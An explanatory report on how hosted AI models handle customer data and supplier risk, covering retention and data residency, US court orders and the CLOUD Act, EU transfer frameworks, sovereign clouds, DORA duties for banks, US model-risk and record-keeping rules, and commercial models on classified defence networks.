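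On Amazon Bedrock, the retention setting applies to one cloud region at a time, and a region that nobody has configured uses each model's default, according to AWS. If a firm set zero retention in Virginia and later started using Frankfurt, the prompts it sends to Fable could be stored there unintentionally. In regions where the firm has set zero retention, Amazon blocks requests to models that require storage.

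AWS says the temporary arrangement ends on December 31, 2026. Eligible Bedrock customers have ZDR for these models until then, after which Amazon will keep all of their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Pogorelec includes Bedrock in the EFS beta, but AWS describes customer-managed keys and storage on Bedrock as planned. A firm that depends on these features should get written confirmation before 2027 that they work on its account, or be ready to switch to another model.

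## Data stored in Europe and orders from US courts

A firm can choose to have Amazon keep its prompts in Frankfurt. Providers call this data residency, a commitment to store data, and sometimes also to process it, in a named region. If the commitment covers only storage, the provider can keep a German clinic's records in Germany but run the model in the United States. Data residency does not by itself put data beyond the reach of foreign law, though many European buyers expect it to. A provider that both stores the records and runs the model in Germany can still have to obey a US court order.

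### What OpenAI's regions include

OpenAI offers data residency to eligible API customers in ten regions. It stores customer content locally whenever a feature needs to store it, but promises to run the model locally in only three of those regions.

| Region | Stores content there | Runs the model there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
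| United Arab Emirates | Yes | For a few models |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No |

The seven storage-only regions give a buyer limited control over where data goes. Suppose a hospital in Leeds picks the UK region and sends discharge letters to be summarised. OpenAI requires customers outside the US region to have a special retention arrangement, and the hospital has chosen zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI then has almost nothing to store in Britain, and the model may process the letters on a server in another country. OpenAI may also store content outside the region temporarily. The UK region would matter more if the hospital used features that keep data, such as uploaded files or overnight batches.

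Residency never applies to what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. OpenAI defines system data as containing no customer content, but it can still show which doctors used a cancer clinic's tool and when, which might interest a journalist or an insurer. System data also includes schemas, so residency doesn't cover patients' names in a schema. Anthropic's health-data arrangement doesn't protect names in schemas either.

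A customer can lose data residency through its own setup. OpenAI lets developers fix a region for a whole project, or leave the project global and choose a region for each request through a different web address. In a global project, a request sent to the ordinary address can run anywhere. A compliance officer would do better to require regional projects than to rely on every developer remembering the right address. Residency also does not cover outside tools that the model calls, or copies that leave the region because a user is travelling.

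OpenAI charges 10% more on residency addresses for eligible models released on or after March 5, 2026. The charge appears to apply in storage-only regions too. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra are unavailable in those regions because they support residency only in the United States and Europe.

### Possession, custody or control

The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of March 2018 requires providers of communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*). A company that stores and processes customers' text over a network very probably counts as such a provider.

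Under this test, the court asks whether the company can get the data. If OpenAI's staff in California can retrieve a file from a disk in Europe, OpenAI controls the file and can't use the disk's location as a defence.

For example, US prosecutors might suspect a German equipment maker of defrauding an American health programme. One of its managers might have discussed the invoices with a model through OpenAI's European region, using a feature that stores the conversation. According to Swire and Daskal, two American legal scholars, the prosecutors must first persuade a US judge that there is probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data precisely. The prosecutors can then serve it on OpenAI in the United States without asking a German court.

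OpenAI could challenge the warrant. Swire and Daskal list undue burden, legal privilege and conflict with another country's law among the possible grounds. Before the Act existed, Microsoft fought a warrant for data stored in Ireland, arguing that the US court had exceeded its authority. Storing data abroad is no longer enough to defeat a warrant, but a provider can still argue that European privacy law forbids the disclosure.

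Under the Act, a US court needs jurisdiction over the company itself, and according to Swire and Daskal it cannot issue a warrant to a company outside US territory. This is the legal reason for buying from a European company. A provider can also hand over only data it holds, so stored text that it cannot decrypt would be of little use to prosecutors.

OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management encrypts stored content with keys from the customer's own key management system. This protects well against a stolen disk, but a buyer should not assume that it would defeat a warrant. OpenAI's software must be able to use the key for as long as the service runs. The feature also works only with the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all American companies, so a customer that uses another system has to copy its keys to one of the three.

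### Microsoft's answers under oath

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France. The senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. They wanted a guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux, under oath, said he could not give one, but added that no such transfer had ever taken place, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* also quotes the sentence "If we are compelled, we provide the data" from the testimony.

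Microsoft says it resists US demands for data stored in Europe and that they hardly ever succeed. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that the company contests ill-founded requests and cited transparency reports in which no European company was affected.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, went further in May 2026, when she told a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence under oath that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said Microsoft systematically contests demands for customers' data and never gives out their encryption keys. She also argued that the CLOUD Act allows only targeted requests approved by a judge, and that Europe has a similar law. Under the EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence, an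 authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is.

Her testimony is good evidence that such disclosures are rare, and the risk to a town hall's building permits is probably very small. But her statement about past disclosures covers French public bodies, not private companies or customers elsewhere in Europe, and it does not change the legal duty that Carniaux admitted. An organisation that US prosecutors could plausibly investigate, such as a bank that handles large dollar payments, has more reason to worry.

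### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

Apart from the reach of US warrants, European buyers need to know whether they may send personal data to a US company at all, because EU law generally forbids sending it to countries without equivalent protection. The European Commission has approved three successive agreements that allow transfers to the United States. The European Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, over US surveillance practices (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

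The surveillance in dispute depends on Section 702 of the US foreign intelligence law, not on the CLOUD Act. Until March 2027, Section 702 lets officials compel US technology providers to help them, according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Congress is considering whether to renew the law while a court ruling on it remains secret.

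The third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The framework makes transfers to those organisations lawful under EU rules, but it does not exempt the data from US warrants.

Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who chaired the Assembly's inquiry, has asked the EU courts to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He argues that the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance lacks independence, and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice that October and was still waiting for a ruling in mid-November 2026.

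The US Supreme Court has since given critics of the framework another argument. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that US companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended the two earlier agreements. By August he was preparing a third challenge.

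In July the board of European data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the framework. US and EU officials told a conference in November that they were confident in the framework. Alex Greenstein, who directs it for the US government, said that the FTC can still police companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data.

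noyb's headline is premature, because the framework stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the court annuls it. The officials are defending their own work, though, and the court has rejected two agreements already. A European clinic that relies on the framework should also have standard contractual clauses in its contract, which are another basis for transfers under the GDPR. Klingvall says the *Slaughter* ruling does not affect these other tools. They would help less if the Court of Justice objected again to US surveillance, since a contract between two companies does not bind the US government.

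### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit

The best-documented test of OpenAI's promises about stored data came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how ChatGPT uses their articles. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, and the plaintiffs feared that this was erasing evidence.

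In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request to preserve all the logs. She asked OpenAI whether it could instead separate the conversations users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would keep any of this data without an order.

On May 13, 2025, an order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order made no exception for Europe and applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

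OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the customers it affected:

| Affected | Not affected |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| ChatGPT Team | ChatGPT Edu |
| API without ZDR | API endpoints under ZDR |

If a lawyer with a Team plan deleted a client's conversation on June 1, OpenAI had to keep a copy long after July 1. It stored these copies in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

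The order did not affect Enterprise and ZDR customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stores Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded them. A different judge, or a judge in a lawsuit about business use, could include them in a similar order. OpenAI had no copies of the prompts and answers that passed through ZDR endpoints, so it had nothing to preserve. It does store files that ZDR customers upload, so it would have had copies of those.

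The order, by contrast, overrode OpenAI's promise to delete. This did not breach the company's terms, which allow longer storage when the law requires it. Most providers' terms contain a similar exception, and a buyer is unlikely to get it removed. A clinic that needs certainty about a particular record should therefore avoid having the provider store it.

The safeguards that de Bilbao described apply to criminal warrants, so they would not have helped these users either. No ChatGPT user had to be suspected of anything, because the court had power over OpenAI as a party to the case and the logs were relevant to the dispute.

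The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing obligations under the order as of September 26, 2025, and filed their terms in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) releases OpenAI from keeping data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI must still keep the other conversations it had set aside, which date from April to September 2025.

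European users got relief after more than four months, through an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers. The relief depended on where a request came from, not on the storage region a European customer had chosen. OpenAI must still preserve the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, wherever the users are. Most of these domains appear to be news sites, and they include British and Spanish ones.

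The plaintiffs also obtained conversations that nobody had deleted. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business.

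eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the sample came from consumer conversations, so it did not include business accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk, given that the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use. Both measures do protect users, and the logs have not become public. But the measures are less reassuring for someone who typed in a long and unusual medical history, which can identify a person even without a name.

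The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider that faces such accusations has good reason to keep more data than its privacy page suggests. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main claims need a trial.

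### Sovereign clouds and European providers

European buyers who want more than storage in Europe can choose services that leave less data, or less control, with US companies. They now depend heavily on those companies; Latombe told the Assembly's hearing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market.

The US companies' own European services change the least for the customer. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data stored and processed in the EU and its close neighbours. This is better than a region that only covers storage, and it reduces the number of transfers that need a legal basis. But Microsoft still runs the service, so a US court can order it to produce the data. Microsoft also sells versions with stronger encryption and fully disconnected versions, which restrict what its staff can access.

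France has a stricter standard for sensitive data. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards cloud services a qualification called SecNumCloud, whose rules are meant to protect them from foreign laws as well as hackers. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, who handles public affairs for Google Cloud, told the Assemblée nationale that Google cannot qualify because its nationality and capital are American.

Google therefore supplies its technology to S3NS, a company that the French defence group Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. S3NS's main service gained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Microsoft has a similar relationship with Bleu, which the French companies Orange and Capgemini created. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft owns no part of Bleu and does not operate it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public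 cloud.

If these descriptions are accurate, a warrant served on Google or Microsoft should not produce customers' data, because neither company holds or controls it. The descriptions come from the US suppliers, who gave them under oath but benefit if buyers believe them. A cautious buyer could ask S3NS or Bleu how it receives software updates and whether American engineers ever connect to its systems to fix faults. Microsoft's use of escorted engineers in China for US defence systems shows that the formal operator may depend on someone else's staff.

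The French clouds still depend on American software, and Geraud de Lescazes himself cited ANSSI's view that no cloud service is 100% French. If the US government restricted exports or a supplier ended its licence, S3NS or Bleu could presumably keep running for a while but might lose security updates and new features. In June 2026 Amazon withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all its customers within days of launch because of a US export-control directive, and storing data in France would not have prevented that.

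The scope of the qualification also matters, as it does with FedRAMP. S3NS's SecNumCloud qualification covers infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages for running software), but not finished applications such as office suites. A hospital that buys a chatbot from a small software company cannot treat it as SecNumCloud-qualified just because it runs on S3NS. The hospital also has to check whether a good enough model is available there.

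Another option is a model from a European company, such as Mistral AI in France, but an American company may still run the servers. Microsoft, for example, offers Mistral's models on Azure. A French clinic that uses one there sends its prompts to Microsoft's computers, and a US warrant could require Microsoft to hand over any copies it keeps.

If the clinic buys from a European company that runs the model on European-owned servers, there may be no US company with access to the data. Swire and Daskal note, however, that US courts can still have jurisdiction over a foreign company with sufficient business or other contacts in the United States. The clinic should ask whether the supplier has an American parent, subsidiary or hosting company.

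| Option | What it removes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US provider, storage in the region only | Long-term storage abroad | Processing abroad and US court orders |
| US provider, storage and processing in Europe | Routine processing outside Europe | US court orders and some data outside the region |
| French-run cloud with US technology | The US company's control of the data | US software, updates and licences |
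| European model on a US cloud | The US model maker | A US cloud company that handles the prompts |
| European model on European-run servers | A US company with access to the data | Possible US jurisdiction through the supplier's business there |

Leaving a US provider can be slow. The French national health data platform began on Microsoft's cloud and started to leave only recently, according to *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's account of the Assembly's July 2026 report. The report calls the platform a failure on every count. It contrasts the platform with the gendarmerie, a national police force with military status, which began moving to free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on less than 2% of its workstations.

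A small clinic has much less to move, and it can make leaving a provider easier by storing its records and past conversations in its own system. It could also run an open-weight model on a server it owns, so there would be no model provider that a US court could order to hand over the clinic's data. Courts in its own country could still order the clinic to hand over whatever it has kept.

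## Banks under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to be able to leave their model provider, whereas a clinic can decide for itself how easily it could leave. Under the Act, banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must manage the risk that their technology fails, including technology they buy from others. The Act's term for such purchases is information and communication technology (ICT) services, which include hosted language models.

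### Why supervisors care about continuity

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to help check payments that its sanctions filter has stopped. The model reads the invoices and earlier correspondence, and an employee then releases or refuses the payment. A two-day outage of the model would not leak confidential data, but it would delay thousands of payments and leave some customers unable to pay their staff. Other banks that use the same provider would have similar problems at the same time. Regulators worry about this kind of shared outage, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

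Suppliers cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report on incidents under the Act, as covered in Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) traces about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Malicious actions made up a fairly small share of the major incidents. Many of the rest were presumably faults and mistakes, which neither encryption nor zero data retention (ZDR) addresses.

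### What a bank must have in place

DORA places the most requirements on a bank when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Checking stopped payments would very probably qualify, but drafting job advertisements would not.

| Duty | Article of DORA | Which services |
| --- | --- | --- |
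| Keep a register of ICT contracts | 28(3) | All |
| Have a written contract with a full description of the service and rules on subcontracting | 30(2) | All |
| Report major incidents to the supervisor | 19 | All |
| Secure rights of access, inspection and audit | 30(3)(e) | Critical or important functions |
| Have an exit strategy and a transition period | 28(8) and 30(3)(f) | Critical or important functions |

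The register covers more than the suppliers a bank pays directly, because a bank may depend on a model developer it has never dealt with. The bank in the example might buy payment-checking software from a small vendor that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on the underlying model developer even when they contract with another software supplier.

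The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract an important function or a material part of it (Advisera, *Article 30*). The bank should ask the vendor who makes the model, who runs it, and whether the vendor can switch to a different one without asking the bank. Even if the vendor considers a switch a routine improvement, it changes the bank's supply chain and replaces the model the bank tested.

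Article 30(3) also gives the bank, its supervisor and any auditor the bank appoints "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, as it might when a model provider serves many customers on the same machines.

A more detailed technical standard, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, sets out how banks can use these rights. A bank may send its own auditors, share an audit with other customers of the provider, or read certifications and reports such as SOC 2. For an important function, it cannot rely only on certificates and the provider's reports year after year. DORA is stricter here than the private market, where buyers often see only a SOC 2 report.

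A bank must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. During an outage, the bank's staff see only error messages while the provider's engineers know the cause, so the bank's reporting depends on how quickly the provider shares information. Article 30 therefore requires the contract to commit the provider to helping the bank when an incident affects the service.

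For important functions, the supplier may also have to take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which hired testers imitate real attackers against the bank's live systems, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026). Supervisors select which banks must run these tests and are unlikely to select most small ones.

### Exit plans and retired models

A bank's exit strategy must cover the possible failure of a provider and a decline in the quality of its service. The contract must require the provider to continue its service during a transition period long enough for the bank to move. Under the technical standard in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, the bank must document an exit plan for each contract and regularly review and test it. The plan must be realistic and account for long interruptions, failed service and unexpected termination.

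For the bank in the example, a realistic test might run 500 of last month's payments through a second provider's model. Staff would compare the results with the original decisions and measure how much slower the work became. They should also try working for a day without a model. Exporting the data is easier than switching models, because instructions that engineers have tuned for one model often work worse on another, and the bank won't discover that from a written plan.

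Providers of language models retire old versions on their own schedule, sometimes while a customer is still happy with them, which is a bigger problem than it is with older software. Before using a model for an important job, a bank validates it by testing whether it performs as expected and where it fails. When the provider retires that version, the bank can no longer use the model it validated. A clause about termination of the service may not help, because the contract is still in force and the provider is offering a newer and probably better model.

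A provider's notice before retiring a model can easily be shorter than the time a bank needs to approve the successor. Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice, and the bank needs 30 days to test the successor on old cases, 30 to run both models side by side and 15 for its risk committee to approve the change. That takes 75 days, so for 15 days the bank must either use a model it has not approved or do the work by hand. It could negotiate longer notice, or start testing each successor on the day of its release. It should also have its software request an exact version, because the provider can switch a general name such as "latest" to a different model overnight.

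When Amazon withdrew Claude Fable 5 without notice in June 2026, any bank already using it would have needed a replacement the same day. The ECB recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank using Fable 5 would have needed a different model as its fallback, because Amazon withdrew Fable 5 in every region and a second cloud selling the same model might not have helped.

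An open-weight model is an attractive fallback because no provider can withdraw a copy the bank has downloaded, so the bank can keep the version it validated for as long as it likes. But a model that sits unused for two years may not work in an outage, so the bank needs to test this plan too.

### The 19 critical suppliers

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) supervise some suppliers directly. The ESAs are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA). They collected banks' registers and assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in important functions and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Suppliers could object before the final decision.

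The ESAs' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but no specialist AI laboratory is on the list, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not under direct oversight.

Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, Business Quarter reports. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but the authorities have set no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation itself, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

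For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate, inspect, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. This improves on audits that the provider arranges and pays for, because the overseer chooses what to examine. The overseer can also see risks that no single bank can, such as hundreds of banks relying on the same data centre.

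The overseer recommends changes but does not run the supplier. If a supplier refuses, the strongest measure falls on its customers. Under Article 42, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. That would be painful where many banks rely on a cloud they cannot quickly replace. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over US cloud companies, even with some of their EU subsidiaries on the list. PayTechLaw puts the initial oversight staff at about 30 supervisors, which is not many for 19 companies of this size.

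Designation means that the financial system depends on a supplier. It does not certify the supplier's quality, and a bank that uses a designated supplier keeps all its own duties.

In July 2026 the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* urged financial firms to prepare for attackers who use the most capable models to find and exploit flaws quickly. It also encourages firms to include AI components in their IT asset inventories. It adds no legal requirements, but the ESAs expect their 2027 examinations of critical suppliers to cover these threats. Lawyers at Goodwin expect banks to ask AI suppliers harder questions as a result, including about their models' limitations and how they fail.

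### Where standard terms fall short

A model provider's ordinary contract mostly covers data protection, which is only part of what DORA requires. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer can request security documents once a year and can audit OpenAI at its own expense, but only as far as data protection law requires. A bank's auditor could not safely rely on that clause to test how OpenAI would restore its service after a data centre fire. OpenAI also promises notice of a personal data breach "without undue delay", but this does not cover an outage that exposes no personal data, which the bank may have to report within a day.

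Anthropic's terms help with some of the formalities. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* has customers in the European Economic Area contract with an Irish company. The *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is part of the same agreement, which fits Article 30's requirement for a single written contract. But this addendum too covers the processing of customer data, and it doesn't give a bank's supervisor the right to inspect or provide for a transition period when the contract ends. A bank that wants to use either company's model for an important function should ask for a further addendum covering these points, outages, subcontractors and notice of model retirement.

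Some larger suppliers have already done this work. Microsoft offers financial customers a document that matches its contracts, clause by clause, to Article 30 and to the EU's standard on subcontracting. This is Microsoft's own reading of the law, so the bank's lawyers still have to check it, and they should also confirm that it covers the particular model, since Microsoft sells other companies' models alongside OpenAI's. The translation company DeepL takes a similar approach in its *DORA Addendum*, which meets Article 30 only together with the main agreement and the data terms.

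The addendum a small firm can get often depends on the plan it buys. Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, lets any regulated financial customer sign a basic DORA addendum online but offers the extra terms for important functions only to Enterprise customers. Cogny's *DORA Addendum* (2026), from a small company that sells AI marketing tools, covers its Cloud plan and excludes the cheaper self-serve one. Neither company is an AI laboratory, but a laboratory would have the same commercial reasons to limit its terms. A payment firm that spends €400 a month on a model would bring the provider €4,800 a year. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time at €300 an hour would cost €6,000, so the provider would lose money by negotiating. A large bank can offer enough revenue to make negotiating worthwhile, and it can credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

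Article 4 of DORA allows smaller and simpler firms to manage risk in proportion to their size. This reduces internal paperwork, but the required contract terms still apply. A small firm's best option is probably to buy the model through a cloud company with a ready-made addendum, even at a higher price. Otherwise, it can avoid using the model for important functions or run an open-weight model itself. Running its own model removes the model provider from the register, but any company that hosts the server must still be listed.

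### US guidance on model risk

US regulators have moved in a different direction. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter under which American banks had tested and documented their models for 15 years.

The new guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank has to use its own governance to decide what controls these systems need. As of July, the agencies were still planning to ask the industry for information about these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management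 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The guidance can cover only part of a process. If a bank uses a language model to pull income figures from payslips and feeds them into an ordinary statistical credit model, the guidance applies only to the credit model. A misread payslip can cause a wrong credit decision just as a flawed formula can, so a sensible bank would test both parts.

The guidance's advice on vendor models is still useful here. It recommends understanding a model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results after purchase, but notes that vendors may withhold code and data. A bank can rarely inspect a hosted language model's training data, so it has to rely more on testing the model's answers and repeat the tests whenever the version changes.

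### Record-keeping and zero data retention

Record-keeping rules also affect how US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, use ZDR. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve many business records, including communications about their business, which they must generally keep for three years.

If a broker asks a model to draft an email recommending a bond and sends the result to a client, the email is a record. Whether the prompt and the rejected drafts are also records depends on what they contain and how the firm uses them, so the firm needs a policy on this before its staff start using the model. If clients exchange messages with the model directly, it is much harder for the firm to leave the model's replies out of its records.

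ZDR doesn't break the rule, because the broker-dealer, not its model provider, must keep the records. But once the provider has discarded the text, the firm can't get it back for an examiner or a client's lawsuit. The firm's own software therefore has to save, at the time of use, each prompt and answer that counts as a record and send it to the firm's archive, preferably with the user's name, the time and the exact model version. A provider's abuse-monitoring logs can't replace this archive, because they normally expire long before the three years are up.

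A firm that uses Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with its own storage already holds copies of its traffic. But a retention period chosen for detecting misuse would delete conversations that count as records years too early, so the firm needs either a separate archive or a much longer retention period for those conversations. The archive must be well protected, because it will eventually hold three years of client conversations that the firm chose zero data retention (ZDR) to keep off someone else's servers.

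## Hosted models on US classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies cannot send classified information to commercial data centres, so cloud companies run commercial models for them in government regions with no connection to the public internet. In 2026 the defence department began removing the model it relied on most in these regions, after a dispute with the supplier over what the military could use it for.

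### Impact Levels and Top Secret regions

The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades cloud services by Impact Level. The levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged Levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them. The levels build on FedRAMP certification and add rules about buildings, staff and connections.

| Grade | Information | Buildings and machines | Provider's staff | Connection |
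| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | Public or of low sensitivity | Commercial data centres shared with other customers | Ordinary background checks | Public internet |
| Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Shared machines, with customers' data kept apart | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
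| Level 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Computing kept apart from that of non-government customers | As for Level 4 | As for Level 4 |
| Level 6 | Up to Secret | Sites approved for classified work | US citizens with a Secret clearance | The department's separate Secret network |
| Top Secret regions | Up to Top Secret | Sites accredited for Top Secret work | US citizens with a Top Secret clearance | Separate Top Secret networks |

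The largest step is from Level 5 to Level 6. An army unit's maintenance schedule might be CUI, which a soldier can handle on an ordinary office computer. The unit's plan of attack is probably Secret, so the soldier has to use a different computer on a different network. Amazon and Microsoft both operate Top Secret regions, which fall outside the Impact Level scale and follow the intelligence agencies' own rules.

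### How a commercial model reaches an isolated network

Anthropic described the process in unusual detail when it sued the U.S. Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the evidence in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

The supplier first needs permission to work on classified projects. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The supplier then gives the model's weights (its trained parameters) to the department or its main contractor. Cleared staff copy them into the isolated region and run the model there. Before anyone uses it in operations, the cloud company and the department test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but does not run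 or supervise the tests.

Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring software cannot block an answer.

A running model does not change by itself, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then goes through the transfer and tests again. Classified users therefore tend to get new models later than the public.

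Delays are common even on unclassified military systems. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's shared AI service. In June the company expected a launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, almost seven months after the announcement.

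### The models available in late 2026

GenAI.mil offers commercial models for unclassified work. OpenAI puts the platform's potential audience at 3 million civilian and military staff, and it had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both joined Google's Gemini there on the same day. The military versions, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, have Level 5 approval, according to Jamison's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026).

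Less is public about classified systems. The best account comes from Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved from Claude to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had moved months earlier.

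| Where | Models | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenAI.mil, unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government | Available since August 31 or earlier |
| Maven, classified | ChatGPT, Grok | In use by September |
| Other classified systems | Claude, being replaced | About 10% of the department's classified AI work still to move on September 10 |

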